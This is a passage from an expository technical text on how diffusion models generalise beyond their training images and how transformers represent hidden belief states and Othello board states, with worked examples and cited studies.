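where p_σ is the distribution of noisy images at level σ. The left-hand side, called the score, is the direction in which the log-probability of the noisy image rises fastest, so each step towards the guess is also a step towards more probable images. They also prove that a denoiser's excess error, added up over all noise levels with the lowest levels counting most, puts a ceiling on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the process and the model. A network that perfectly denoised everything the process could produce would therefore have the same outputs as the process, but training supplies only a sample.

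### A perfect denoiser for two training points

Suppose the training set consists of two numbers, −1 and +1. Given a noisy value y, the weight of +1 is proportional to e^(−(y−1)²/2σ²) and the weight of −1 to e^(−(y+1)²/2σ²). After we cancel the common factors, the weighted mean is

f(y) = (e^(y/σ²) − e^(−y/σ²)) / (e^(y/σ²) + e^(−y/σ²)) = tanh(y/σ²).

The table follows one sample that starts at 0.6, with the noise level halving at each step until the last.

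| Noise level σ | Current value y | Best guess tanh(y/σ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1.00 | |

At first the guess is close to zero, because either training point could have produced the noisy value. As the noise falls, the guess moves to +1 and the sample follows. A sample that starts at −0.6 would end at −1, and only one that starts at exactly 0 would end somewhere other than +1 or −1.

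With real images, the formula has one weight per training image, and the nearest image ends up with practically all of the total weight. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes this as positive feedback, because a training image gains weight as the sample gets closer to it, and then pulls the sample toward it more strongly.

Suppose the real process produces every number between −1 and 1 with equal probability, and the two training points happened to fall at the ends. At low noise, the best denoiser for this process returns roughly its input y, so a sample at 0.3 stays about where it is. The best denoiser for the training set rises steeply from −1 to 1 around zero, where its slope is 1/σ², or 100 when the noise level σ is 0.1. A network that learned a gentler slope would do worse on the training objective but would be closer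 to the best denoiser for the process.

### Mosaics of training patches

Kamb and Ganguli trace this useful failure to the design of convolutional networks. Such a network is local, meaning that it computes each pixel of its guess from a window of nearby pixels. It also uses the same weights at every position, which gives it a shift symmetry. If the noisy image moves five pixels to the left, so does the guess, apart from effects at the borders. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best denoiser that obeys these two restrictions.

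With shift symmetry alone, the denoiser can return only training images and shifted copies of them. A local denoiser compares the window around each pixel with the windows at the same place in the training images, so the left side of a picture can approach one training image while the right side approaches another. With both restrictions, a window can match a window from anywhere in any training image. The denoiser then produces a mosaic in which every pixel equals the central pixel of the training window that most resembles its surroundings.

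Their simplest example has only two training images, one all black and one all white, and windows of three by three pixels that wrap around at the edges. In a finished image, each pixel must have the majority colour of its window. Vertical stripes meet this condition if every stripe is at least two pixels wide, because each pixel then shares its colour with at least six of the nine pixels in its window, counting itself. On a grid of 32 by 32 pixels, vertical stripes alone allow about 4.9 million different images.

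To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, small colour photographs and celebrity faces. They then gave each network and the formula the same starting noise. The formula needs no training because it works directly from the training images. They took only its window size, which shrinks as the noise falls, from the trained networks. They measured the match between the resulting images by r², which is 1 when one image accounts for all the variation in the other's pixels. In the detailed results, the best-fitting version of the formula has a median r² between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the network and the data. The abstract gives higher figures for two of the data sets, including 0.95 instead of 0.90 for the colour photographs. This is an unusually strong result because the formula predicts individual new images, not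 just their average properties.

The formula even reproduces the networks' mistakes. The networks trained on clothing sometimes produced trousers with three legs or tops with three arms, and the formula often did too when it started from the same noise. Late in sampling, the windows are less than about five pixels wide, so a window on one trouser leg contains no information about how many other legs there are, and the picture can gain a leg that looks fine locally.

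The formula has no variable for the number of legs, the garment or the camera. If the networks work the way the formula does, they meet neither of Kaplan and Craver's conditions for sharing a mechanism with the process that produced the training images. But Kamb and Ganguli compared only the outputs of the formula and the networks, which could match even if the two work differently inside.

### From memorising to generalising

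The network's design cannot fully explain why image generators produce images that are not in the training set. Kamb and Ganguli used two kinds of convolutional network, and one of them, the U-Net, can in principle use the entire image when it computes each pixel. This leaves it able to memorise whole images, and it does so when the training set is small.

Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained pairs of U-Nets on sets of face photographs with no image in common, and gave both networks in a pair the same starting noise. With 1 to 100 images per set, each network returned near-copies of its own training images. With 1,000, each output resembled a training image but had distortions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces, which no longer resembled images in either set.

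Neither network was trained on the other's photographs, so the shared face must come from what the two sets have in common, together with the networks' inductive bias. This is good evidence that the networks learned something general, but weaker evidence that they learned the right distribution, because two networks with the same bias can make the same error. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found an error of this kind when they trained networks on artificial images whose ideal denoiser they knew. The networks came close to the ideal but kept some wave-like patterns that follow the shapes in the image, which the ideal denoiser would have removed. Nobody can make a similar comparison for photographs, because their ideal denoiser is unknown.

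Whether a model copies its training images also depends on how long it is trained. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained U-Nets with about 4 million weights on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale faces of 32 by 32 pixels. They counted an output as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. Memorised outputs first appeared after about 300 steps per training image, which is 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and nearly 10 million for the largest set. On these figures, a network trained on fewer than about 330 images would start to copy them before its image quality levelled off.

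Bonnaire and colleagues used each network's whole training set at every step, so that after any given number of steps every network had processed each of its images equally often. Memorisation still set in later for larger sets, so networks with small sets do not memorise sooner only because each image comes up more often.

Their explanation resembles the two-point example. At low noise, the best denoiser for a finite training set changes abruptly between one training image and the next. Neural networks learn smooth functions faster than abrupt ones, and the smooth function they learn early is close to the best denoiser for the process that produced the data. They learn the abrupt changes only after much longer training. Bonnaire and colleagues derive the same two stages mathematically for a simplified network. They also expect that if the training set is large enough, the network will lack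 the capacity to memorise it, however long it trains.

Their largest U-Net had about 16 million weights. They used a simpler training algorithm than most developers do, but the usual algorithm produced the same two stages in a check on artificial data. Earlier work that they cite found that the large commercial models Stable Diffusion and DALL·E can reproduce some of their training images.

### Networks with attention

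Many image generators also use attention, an operation that breaks the assumption of locality by letting distant parts of an image influence each other directly. Kamb and Ganguli still applied their formula, unchanged, to a publicly available U-Net with attention layers, trained on the small colour photographs. Over 100 images, the median r² was about 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the formula that can only memorise. In the largest group of outputs, the formula produced an incoherent patchwork and the network produced a similar picture with a recognisable object. Often the network had sharpened part of the patchwork into a foreground object and smoothed the rest into a background.

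Other generators replace the convolutional network with a transformer. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (2024) reports that these models lack the wave-like patterns that Kadkhodaie and colleagues found, and *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) reports the same. Locality still seems to matter. The 2024 study found that diffusion transformers generalise better when their attention is mostly local, and that restricting attention to local windows improved results when training data were scarce.

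The theory of why transformers work so well in diffusion models is at an early stage. *Transformers Learn the Optimal DDPM Denoiser for Multi-Token GMMs* (2026) describes the reasons for their success as "much less explored", and it analyses transformers trained on mixtures of bell curves, which are far simpler than photographs. Kamb and Ganguli's precise predictions therefore concern small convolutional networks and are weaker evidence about the generators that most people use.

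### Perspective

A patchwork can reproduce skin or brickwork well, since a small window contains most of what matters in these textures. But a camera's optics also link pixels on opposite sides of a picture. In the simplest model of a camera, a point at (X, Y, Z), where Z is its distance in front of the lens, appears in the picture at (X/Z, Y/Z). If two straight rails run along the ground at X = −1 and X = 1, both with Y = −1, they appear at (−0.5, −0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) at a distance of 2, and at (−0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) at a distance of 10. As the distance grows, both rails approach (0, 0), their vanishing point. Any other line parallel to the rails approaches the same point, including the edge of a roof far above them. To draw the roof correctly, a generator must slope its edge toward the point where the rails converge.

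Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, tested whether generated images can be distinguished from photographs. They collected hundreds of thousands of photographs of rooms and streets, captioned them automatically, and used generators to make images from the captions. For indoor scenes, a classifier with access to the pixels separated the generated images from the photographs almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a random generated image a higher "generated" score than a random photograph, so guessing gives 0.5. If generated images had the same distribution as the photographs, no classifier could do better than 0.5.

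The pixel classifier could have relied on slight peculiarities of texture, so the researchers selected the images on which it did no better than chance. They then trained three more classifiers without the pixels. One received only the outlines of objects and their shadows, one only the straight lines in the image, and one only an estimate of its perspective. On the selected images, the classifier that used lines reached an AUC of 0.82 for indoor scenes, and the one that used perspective reached 0.84 for outdoor scenes. The three classifiers were trained on images from one generator, Kandinsky 3, but also worked on images from DALL·E 3, Adobe Firefly and others, with the exception of DeepFloyd. A classifier trained on DeepFloyd's images could detect them.

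The generated images differed from these photographs in geometry as well as texture. Some of the differences may not be optical errors, because some of the photographs came from collections made for driving research, and a generator trained on other pictures may favour other camera angles. But maps of the regions that most affected the classifiers' scores point to real errors in individual images, such as chairs in one room with shadows from different light sources. Sarkar and colleagues suspect that more data alone would not fix these errors. They attribute them to the difficulty of coordinating details over long distances in an image, which fits Kamb and Ganguli's explanation of extra limbs.

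Later evidence on perspective is patchy. *ControlVP* (2025) reports that parallel lines in generated images still frequently fail to meet at a single vanishing point, but the generators it names as state of the art date from 2023. PetaPixel's *Three Ways to Spot a Fake, AI-Generated ‘Photo’* (2025) describes how the forensic researcher Hany Farid checks vanishing points and shadows. The article also asserts that AI-generated photos lack coherent vanishing points, which is too strong as a general rule because even the 2023 classifiers missed some generated images.

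Changing how a generator is trained can reduce the problem. *iADD* (2026) trained an image generator using an automatic vanishing-point score as a reward. The score rose, and people in a user study preferred the resulting images to those of competing methods. Reflections pose a similar problem, because what a mirror shows depends on objects elsewhere in the room. *Fill My Mirror* (2026) used the geometry of the scene to fill in mirrors more accurately than general editing models.

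### Shadows

A recent test of shadows had more favourable results. In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) used pairs of real photographs, one of an empty scene and one taken after somebody had placed an object in it. They digitally removed the object's shadow and asked FLUX.1-Kontext-dev, an image-editing model, to add one without specifying its direction. Three human judges rated the new shadow's direction as correct in 85.9% of scenes. When the researchers supplied a shadow that pointed the wrong way, the model corrected it in 83.2% of scenes.

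Morita and colleagues' other results make it unlikely that the editor scored well by always drawing shadows in the most common direction. They had vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, classify the new shadows as falling left, down or right, and gave each direction equal weight in the score. The answers matched the true direction 65.0% of the time. Telling the editor the true direction raised this only slightly, to 67.9%, and with random directions it was 30.7%. The editor must therefore have used cues in the scene, such as other shadows or the shading on the object.

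The vision-language models could not do this themselves. With the shadow removed, the 19 open models averaged 35.6% on the same question, where guessing gives 33.3%, and the best commercial model reached 50.8%. People scored 85.7%. When shown a correct shadow next to a wrong one, most of the models picked the correct one at close to chance. Skill at producing valid examples and skill at judging them can evidently exist separately in practice, as in Kearns and colleagues' theory, although here the two skills were tested in different models.

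The editor had an easier task than a generator that starts from pure noise, because the rest of the scene was a photograph and therefore already consistent. The test also covers only the rough direction of a shadow, not its length or softness, or the effect of several lamps. It still provides some evidence for the claim of same responses, because placing an object in a room is an intervention and the editor usually predicted one of its effects correctly. A network can do this without representing the light source as a separate variable, for example by copying the direction of a neighbouring shadow. If it does, it should make mistakes when that shadow comes from a different lamp.

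## What a model must remember about the past to predict well

An image editor that copies the direction of a neighbouring shadow needs only what is visible in the picture. For some sequences, however, no fixed-length stretch of visible data is enough. To predict them correctly, a model has to keep track of something that has no symbol of its own in the data.

### The even process

A standard example is the even process, a machine with two states that prints 0s and 1s. In state A, it prints 0 and stays in A, or prints 1 and moves to B, each with probability 1/2. In state B, it always prints 1 and returns to A. The 1s therefore come in runs of even length, as in 0110111100, while runs of 0s can have any length. A hidden Markov model is a machine like this one, which moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and prints a symbol at each step.

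After "0 1", the next symbol is certainly 1, because a run of 1s can't end at an odd length. After "0 1 1", the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A predictor only has to track whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even, which takes a single bit that flips at every 1 and resets at every 0.

Suppose a model predicts from a table of the last k symbols. This works as long as at least one of those symbols is a 0. If all k are 1s, the start of the run isn't in the table, so the model can't tell whether the run's length is odd or even. A larger k makes this rarer but never impossible. *Prediction, Retrodiction, and The Amount of Information Stored in the Present* (2009) notes that no finite Markov chain, a model that predicts from a fixed number of past symbols, can express the process.

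The table's errors are large but rare. One in 32 ten-symbol windows contains only 1s. In that case the table can do no better than give 1 a probability of 2/3, when the right answer is either 1/2 or 1. Averaged over all symbols, this adds about 0.008 bits per symbol to the 0.67 bits that no predictor can avoid. With a window of twenty, it adds about 0.0002 bits. A predictor can therefore be nearly perfect, though not perfect, without the hidden state. Because tracking that state would improve its predictions so little, a network might learn something like the table instead.

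### Causal states

Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, worked out what a perfect predictor has to remember about any process whose statistics do not change over time. Take two pasts, x and x′, each consisting of everything the process has printed so far. They belong to the same causal state if

P(future | x) = P(future | x′) for every possible future.

We can find the causal states by first grouping pasts that give the same probabilities for the next symbol, then splitting any group whose pasts give different probabilities for the next two symbols, then the next three, and so on. In the even process, this leaves one group of pasts that end in an even number of 1s and another of pasts that end in an odd number.

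Shalizi and Crutchfield proved that no summary of the past predicts better than the causal state, and that no smaller summary predicts as well. A summary that merged pasts from two causal states would have to average two different predictions, so it would predict worse. Any summary that predicts as well as the causal states must therefore keep them all separate, though it may also make distinctions that don't improve prediction. They measure the size of a summary by its entropy. The even process spends two thirds of its time in state A, so its causal states have an entropy of 0.92 bits. The smallest summary is also unique, except that its states can be renamed and pasts with zero probability can be assigned to any state.

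The current causal state and the next symbol determine the next causal state, so a predictor can update its summary of the past without rereading earlier symbols.

These theorems support part of Sutskever's argument, because a perfect predictor must make certain distinctions whatever its design. But Shalizi and Crutchfield use "causal" in what they describe as an extremely weak sense: one kind of event causes another if the second regularly follows the first. Causal states depend only on the probabilities of the observed data, so two processes with the same distribution have the same causal states, even if they would respond differently to an intervention, as the coin processes did.

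### What a perfect predictor can leave out

Suppose the machine behind the even process also has a lamp that switches on or off each time the machine prints a 0. The machine now has four states, because the lamp can be on or off in either A or B. The lamp doesn't affect which symbols the machine prints, so the process still has only two causal states.

Brodjian and colleagues point out that, as a general rule, a simulator's state already contains everything relevant to its future observations, so the causal state can be coarser than the simulator's state but not finer. They add that representing distinctions irrelevant to prediction is no more useful for a larger model than for a small one. The limit on how fine the causal state can be assumes that the past reveals the simulator's state. If it doesn't, we have to compare the causal state with the probabilities a well-informed observer would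 assign to the possible states, and there can be many more sets of probabilities than states.

Giving users more ways to interact with a process can bring more of the process's state into the causal state. Suppose the machine has a button that makes it print whether the lamp is on. Two pasts then belong to the same causal state only if they give the same future however somebody uses the button. The machine now has four causal states, and a good predictor must also track whether it has printed an odd or even number of 0s since the last report. Brodjian and colleagues applied the same reasoning to camera viewpoints and used it to change how they trained their Rayworld models.

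### Belief states

An observer who knows exactly how a machine works may still not know which state it is in. The observer's probabilities for the possible states make up a belief state. After each new symbol x, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of state j:

b′(j) = Σᵢ b(i) P(x, j | i) / P(x).

Here b(i) is the old probability of state i, and P(x, j | i) is the probability that a machine in state i prints x and moves to j. Dividing by P(x), the probability the observer gave to x beforehand, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

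Someone who starts reading the even process at a random point assigns probability 2/3 to state A and 1/3 to state B. Suppose the first symbol is 1. The chance that the machine was in A, printed 1 and moved to B is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The chance that it was in B, printed 1 and moved to A is also 1/3, so the two states are now equally likely. A second 1 returns the probabilities to 2/3 and 1/3, and they keep alternating until the first 0. Only A can print a 0, so the observer knows the state from then on. *Agentic Information Theory* (2025) accordingly gives the process two transient states for an observer, in addition to its two permanent ones.

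For many processes, the observer never becomes certain of the hidden state. One example is Mess3, which has three hidden states, each with its own letter (A, B or C). In the version most of the experiments use, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then prints the resulting state's letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

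| Letters seen so far | State 1 (letter A) | State 2 (letter B) | State 3 (letter C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

Since the three probabilities add up to 1, we can plot each belief state as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. Each letter maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, and the next letter does the same to that copy. The points an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

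### Looking for belief states in a transformer

The fractal is a specific structure that researchers can look for inside a network. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to predict the next letter of Mess3 sequences. It had four layers and could read up to ten letters. They gave it no information about the hidden states.

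They then ran the possible input sequences through the trained network and recorded its residual stream, a list of 64 numbers at each position, to which every layer adds its output. For each input, they calculated the correct belief state b. They used ordinary linear regression to find a matrix W and a vector c such that b ≈ Wa + c, where a is the list of 64 numbers. The regression's outputs closely reproduced the fractal when plotted in the triangle, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

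A regression with 64 inputs can fit patterns that mean little, so Shai and colleagues ran several checks. The fractal still appeared when they fitted the regression to 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression put every point in the middle of the triangle. The fractal also emerged gradually during training, which suggests that the network's design alone did not produce it. Comparisons with untrained networks matter because *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) found that, in its easier cases, an untrained transformer showed nearly the same pattern of transitions between states as a trained one.

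The Mess3 result has a simpler explanation, however. The correct probabilities for the next letter are a linear function of the belief state, and in Mess3 this function can be inverted. Any network that represents those probabilities linearly therefore also represents the belief state, whether or not it uses the belief state for anything else.

A second experiment separates belief states from next-bit probabilities. The RRXOR process prints two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between belief states with the distances between their representations in the network, and found an R² of 0.95. For distances between next-bit probabilities, the R² was only 0.31. So the network had kept distinctions that made no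 difference to its next prediction. No single layer contained all of these distinctions, and the regression recovered them only from the activations of all the layers together.

A network trained to predict one symbol at a time can predict better if it distinguishes pasts that give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for later ones. Shai and colleagues use a process that repeats the cycle 0, 1, random bit. If somebody starts reading at an unknown point and sees "0 1", the next symbol must be the random bit, so it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The same is true after "1 0", because that 0 is equally likely to be the random bit, which is followed by 0, or the start of a cycle, which is followed by 1. But the symbol after next is certainly 0 in the first case, while in the second it is 1 three quarters of the time. A model that treated the two pasts as equivalent would predict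 the next symbol just as well but would do worse on the one after.

Shalizi and Crutchfield's theory implies that a recurrent network, which carries forward a running summary and cannot reread earlier symbols, must store everything relevant to the whole future to predict each next symbol perfectly. Shai and colleagues say it is much less obvious that this applies to transformers, which can look back at earlier symbols and work out later what they did not store. They cite a transformer with hand-set weights that solves RRXOR perfectly without a linear representation of the belief states. The theory therefore did not guarantee the linear representations that experiments found in trained transformers. The 2024 experiments did not test whether the networks use these representations to predict.

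### Language models trained on real text

The networks in the experiments above learned only from the output of small hidden Markov models. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, looked for belief states in six open-source language models trained on ordinary data, the largest with about 9 billion parameters. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they designed for the study. To predict such a sequence well, a language model must first learn the process's rules from the prompt.

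The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Balcells and colleagues then trained linear probes, small models that read a chosen variable out of a network's activations, to recover the belief state late in the sequence. Probes on the best layer reached an R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and the process. The researchers then replaced the part of the activations that the probes had identified. Predictions stayed about as good when the replacement matched the correct belief state, but became much worse when it matched an unrelated one. This is direct evidence, missing from the 2024 study, that the models use this information.

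For each family of processes, the median accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model, only matched that of a table that uses just the last three to five letters. Predictions read directly from the middle layers were usually closer to the correct probabilities than the model's own output, so the models seem to contain information that their output does not fully use. Balcells and colleagues chose processes that the models could predict well, so their results show what happens when a model picks up a process from its prompt, but not how often this happens.

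Sequences of the letters F, Q and V are also very unlike English. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) hid an artificial variable in otherwise ordinary prose to get closer to English. While a language model was writing, a program pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction usually stayed the same for about 20 tokens and then changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea trained a new 110-million-parameter model on 400,000 short documents written this way, and compared its activations with the beliefs of an ideal observer who knew both the ring and the writing model.

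A linear probe on the new model recovered these beliefs with an R² of 0.49. It identified the active direction correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer and 12.5% for guessing. Jerpelea concludes that the model tracks the belief state. But a control model, trained on text in which the variable could jump to any of the other seven directions, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the score therefore doesn't depend on having learned the ring, and could come from recognising the directions in recent text. The average activations for each direction are better evidence for the ring. Of the 2,520 ways to arrange eight items on a ring, the true order was the best fit to these averages in the new model but not in the control model.

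In natural text, nobody knows the hidden variables in advance. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a pretrained language model for groups of features arranged like the belief triangle or its higher-dimensional versions. Only one candidate group passed both prediction and intervention tests. The paper leaves open whether language models encode belief states about things like a word's grammatical role or the kind of passage in the input.

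### Generating can take less memory than predicting

Mess3 needs three states to produce its letters, but a perfect predictor of it needs infinitely many belief states. In *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes*, Ruebeck, James and colleagues (2017) studied the gap between the memory needed to generate a process and the memory needed to predict it, using processes simple enough to solve exactly. They introduce the gap with a mouse running from a fox. The mouse has to generate a path and the fox has to predict it, and generating the path may take less memory.

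One of their processes is the perturbed coin, in which each symbol differs from the last with probability p. If p = 0.45, a symbol repeats 55% of the time. A perfect predictor has to remember the last symbol, which takes one full bit because 0 and 1 are equally common. Yet the past contains only about 0.007 bits of information about the future. The predictor still needs one bit however close p is to 0.5, unless p is exactly 0.5.

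A generator can instead select at random, after each symbol, how to produce the next one. With probability 0.1 it repeats the symbol it has just printed, and with probability 0.9 it tosses a fair coin. The symbol then repeats with probability 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55, as it should. The generator has to store only the selection, which is "print 0" 5% of the time, "print 1" 5% of the time and "toss" the other 90%. The entropy of these three states is 0.57 bits. The mathematician Wolfgang Löhr devised this generator. Ruebeck and colleagues found the smallest possible one, which has two states and needs about 0.44 bits for this process.

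Löhr's generator needs less memory than a predictor because it can discard information that the predictor must keep. Once the generator has chosen to toss a coin, it no longer needs the last symbol. A predictor has access only to the symbols, not to that choice, so it must keep the last symbol in case it matters. In general, a predictor's state must be a function of the past, but a generator's state can also include random choices that have not yet shown up in its output. These choices carry information about the future that the past does not contain.

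The figures in bits are averages that assume we can compress the memories of many copies of the machine together. A single machine still needs a whole binary digit to store two states. The gap for Mess3 does not depend on this assumption, because the number of states differs.

Autoregressive models need the memory that prediction requires, even when people use them only to generate. Their only random choices are the tokens, which are visible immediately, so the network cannot save memory the way Löhr's generator does. Shai and colleagues similarly say that pretrained models learn more than a generative model of their data, because they also learn to infer which state the process is in.

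A transformer can still access earlier tokens, so it may compute part of what it would otherwise have to remember. The belief state after 1,000 tokens results from 1,000 successive updates, and a transformer has far fewer layers than that. But it can combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes only ten rounds. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes a transformer that combines belief updates in such a tree, whose depth grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length. The construction proves that such a network is possible, but not that training produces one.

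These results bear on whether a network can share a mechanism with the process it predicts. At any moment, Mess3 is in exactly one of its three states. The activations that Shai and colleagues measured encode a probability for each state, so they correspond to an observer's knowledge of the process, not to a component of it. Kaplan and Craver's conditions require a correspondence with components, so on this evidence even a network that predicted Mess3 perfectly would not meet them.

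A diffusion model is less restricted than an autoregressive one, because its starting noise can determine parts of the output before they appear. Ruebeck and colleagues' calculations cover only sequences of 0s and 1s, so we can't use them to work out how much memory, if any, an image generator saves this way.

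## What a model's inner representations reveal about the process

The transformers that learned Mess3 and RRXOR had to track only a few hidden states. A board game has many more states, and researchers know its rules exactly, so it is a harder test of whether a network that predicts a process also represents the process's state.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, each represented by an arbitrary token. The network had no information about the board's layout, the discs' colours or the rules.

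After training, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because another version trained without any of the games that open on C5, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong. A probe with one hidden layer got 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

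*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes for these labels were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for black and white.

Describing discs as "black" and "white" gives the same information as describing them as "mine" and "yours" if we know whose turn it is. Let m be 1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be 1 if Black moves next and −1 if White does. A disc is black when mt = 1 and white when mt = −1. A linear probe can't compute a disc's colour from m and t, because it can only add them, not multiply them. The network's representation resembles the rival one in Zhang and colleagues'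 theory, which stored a and ab instead of a and b. It suits the task, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players when discs are "mine" and "yours". So a probe may fail only because the researcher looked for the wrong variable.

### Reading a variable and showing that the network uses it

A successful probe shows that the activations contain some information, but the network might not use it. In principle, one part of the activations could contain a perfect record of the board while the later layers use only another part.

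To rule this out, Li and colleagues edited the network's activations until the probe classified a chosen disc as the opposite colour, then let the network finish its computation. If the edited board had ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most likely moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The edit reduced the average number of errors per board from 2.68, when the predictions still fitted the original board, to 0.12. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game could reach, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have seen those boards in training, so it must have computed the legal moves from the edited activations.

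Nanda and colleagues got similar results by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations at each layer. They also found that from about halfway through a game, the correct set of legal moves often appears at an earlier layer than the complete board does, so the network must have another way to find legal moves in those cases. A cruder method may be enough late in a game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board representation still changed the network's predictions in these positions, so it seems to use both methods.

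In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Mistral and LLaMA-2, on Othello. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board and that the models' board features were very similar.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turned this kind of experiment into a set of criteria. A network contains a world model, in their sense, if a simple function can recover a simplified description of the world from its activations. They then add conditions to exclude trivial cases:

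- The world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can recover the same description from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no equally simple function can recover it from the output.
- It is *causal* if changing it changes some aspect of the output in the way the description predicts.

The belief states in Mess3 would not count as emergent under these criteria, because they can be worked out from the next-letter probabilities. Accuracy alone does not meet the criteria, which also depend on what happens inside a network. For example, a program could predict every position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table without containing a model of the game.

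Their definition covers only the state of the world, and they leave the rules that change it to later work. They also expect general-purpose systems to contain at best *local* world models, which work for some kinds of input and not for others.

### When edits work

Othello-GPT met all three conditions, but a model trained on a different process might not. Brodjian and colleagues tested this by training the same kind of transformer, with eight blocks of layers and about 25 million weights, on several versions of Othello and of Rayworld. Some of the networks were hard to edit, but poor prediction can't explain this, because every network predicted almost as well as possible.

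The researchers compared three ways of editing the activations. The first, pseudoinverse injection, makes the smallest change that moves a linear probe's reading to a chosen value. The second, gradient steering, adjusts the activations in 100 small steps until a nonlinear probe's reading approaches that value. Both depend on the directions the probes found. The third, the inverse map, is a small network trained to do the opposite of a probe. It predicts activations from the simulator's state, and these predictions replace the model's own activations.

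Since the researchers wrote the simulators, they could make the same change there and see what should happen next. They compared the results with an Edit Index:

Edit Index = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new).

Here d_new is the distance between the network's prediction and the correct next observation in the edited world, and d_old is its distance from the correct next observation in the original world. Both distances cover only the parts of the observation that the edit should change. An index of −1 means the edit had no effect, and +1 means it had exactly the intended effect. If d_old is three times d_new, the index is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. Brodjian and colleagues count an edit as successful if the index is at least 0.4 and the error over the whole observation falls by at least a quarter.

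They created three simpler versions of Othello by changing two rules. Easier placement lets a player put a disc next to any disc of the same colour. Without flipping, discs keep their original colour. In the table, a probe score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the most common value.

| Version of Othello | Linear probe on the list of moves | Linear probe on the activations | Pseudoinverse injection | Gradient steering | Inverse map |
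|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Easier placement | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Easier placement, no flipping | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

In standard Othello, all three methods worked. In the last version, the probe read the board perfectly but every edit failed. This happened because, without flipping, the standard placement rule fixes the colour of every disc in advance. The game opens with two black and two white discs arranged as on a chessboard, black on one shade of square and white on the other. While this pattern holds, all discs on a diagonal have the same colour, so a player can trap an opposing disc only along a row or column. Colours alternate there, so the player traps exactly one disc, and the new disc lands two squares from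 another of its own colour, on the same shade of square. The pattern therefore lasts the whole game.

The probe can thus determine a disc's colour from its square. It scores 1.000 even on an untrained network, so this board representation fails the criterion for a learned world model. The edit is meant to put a black disc on a square where only white discs ever appear. The training data don't show what should follow, and the network never needs to represent a disc's colour separately from its square. In computational mechanics terms, colour adds nothing to the causal state here.

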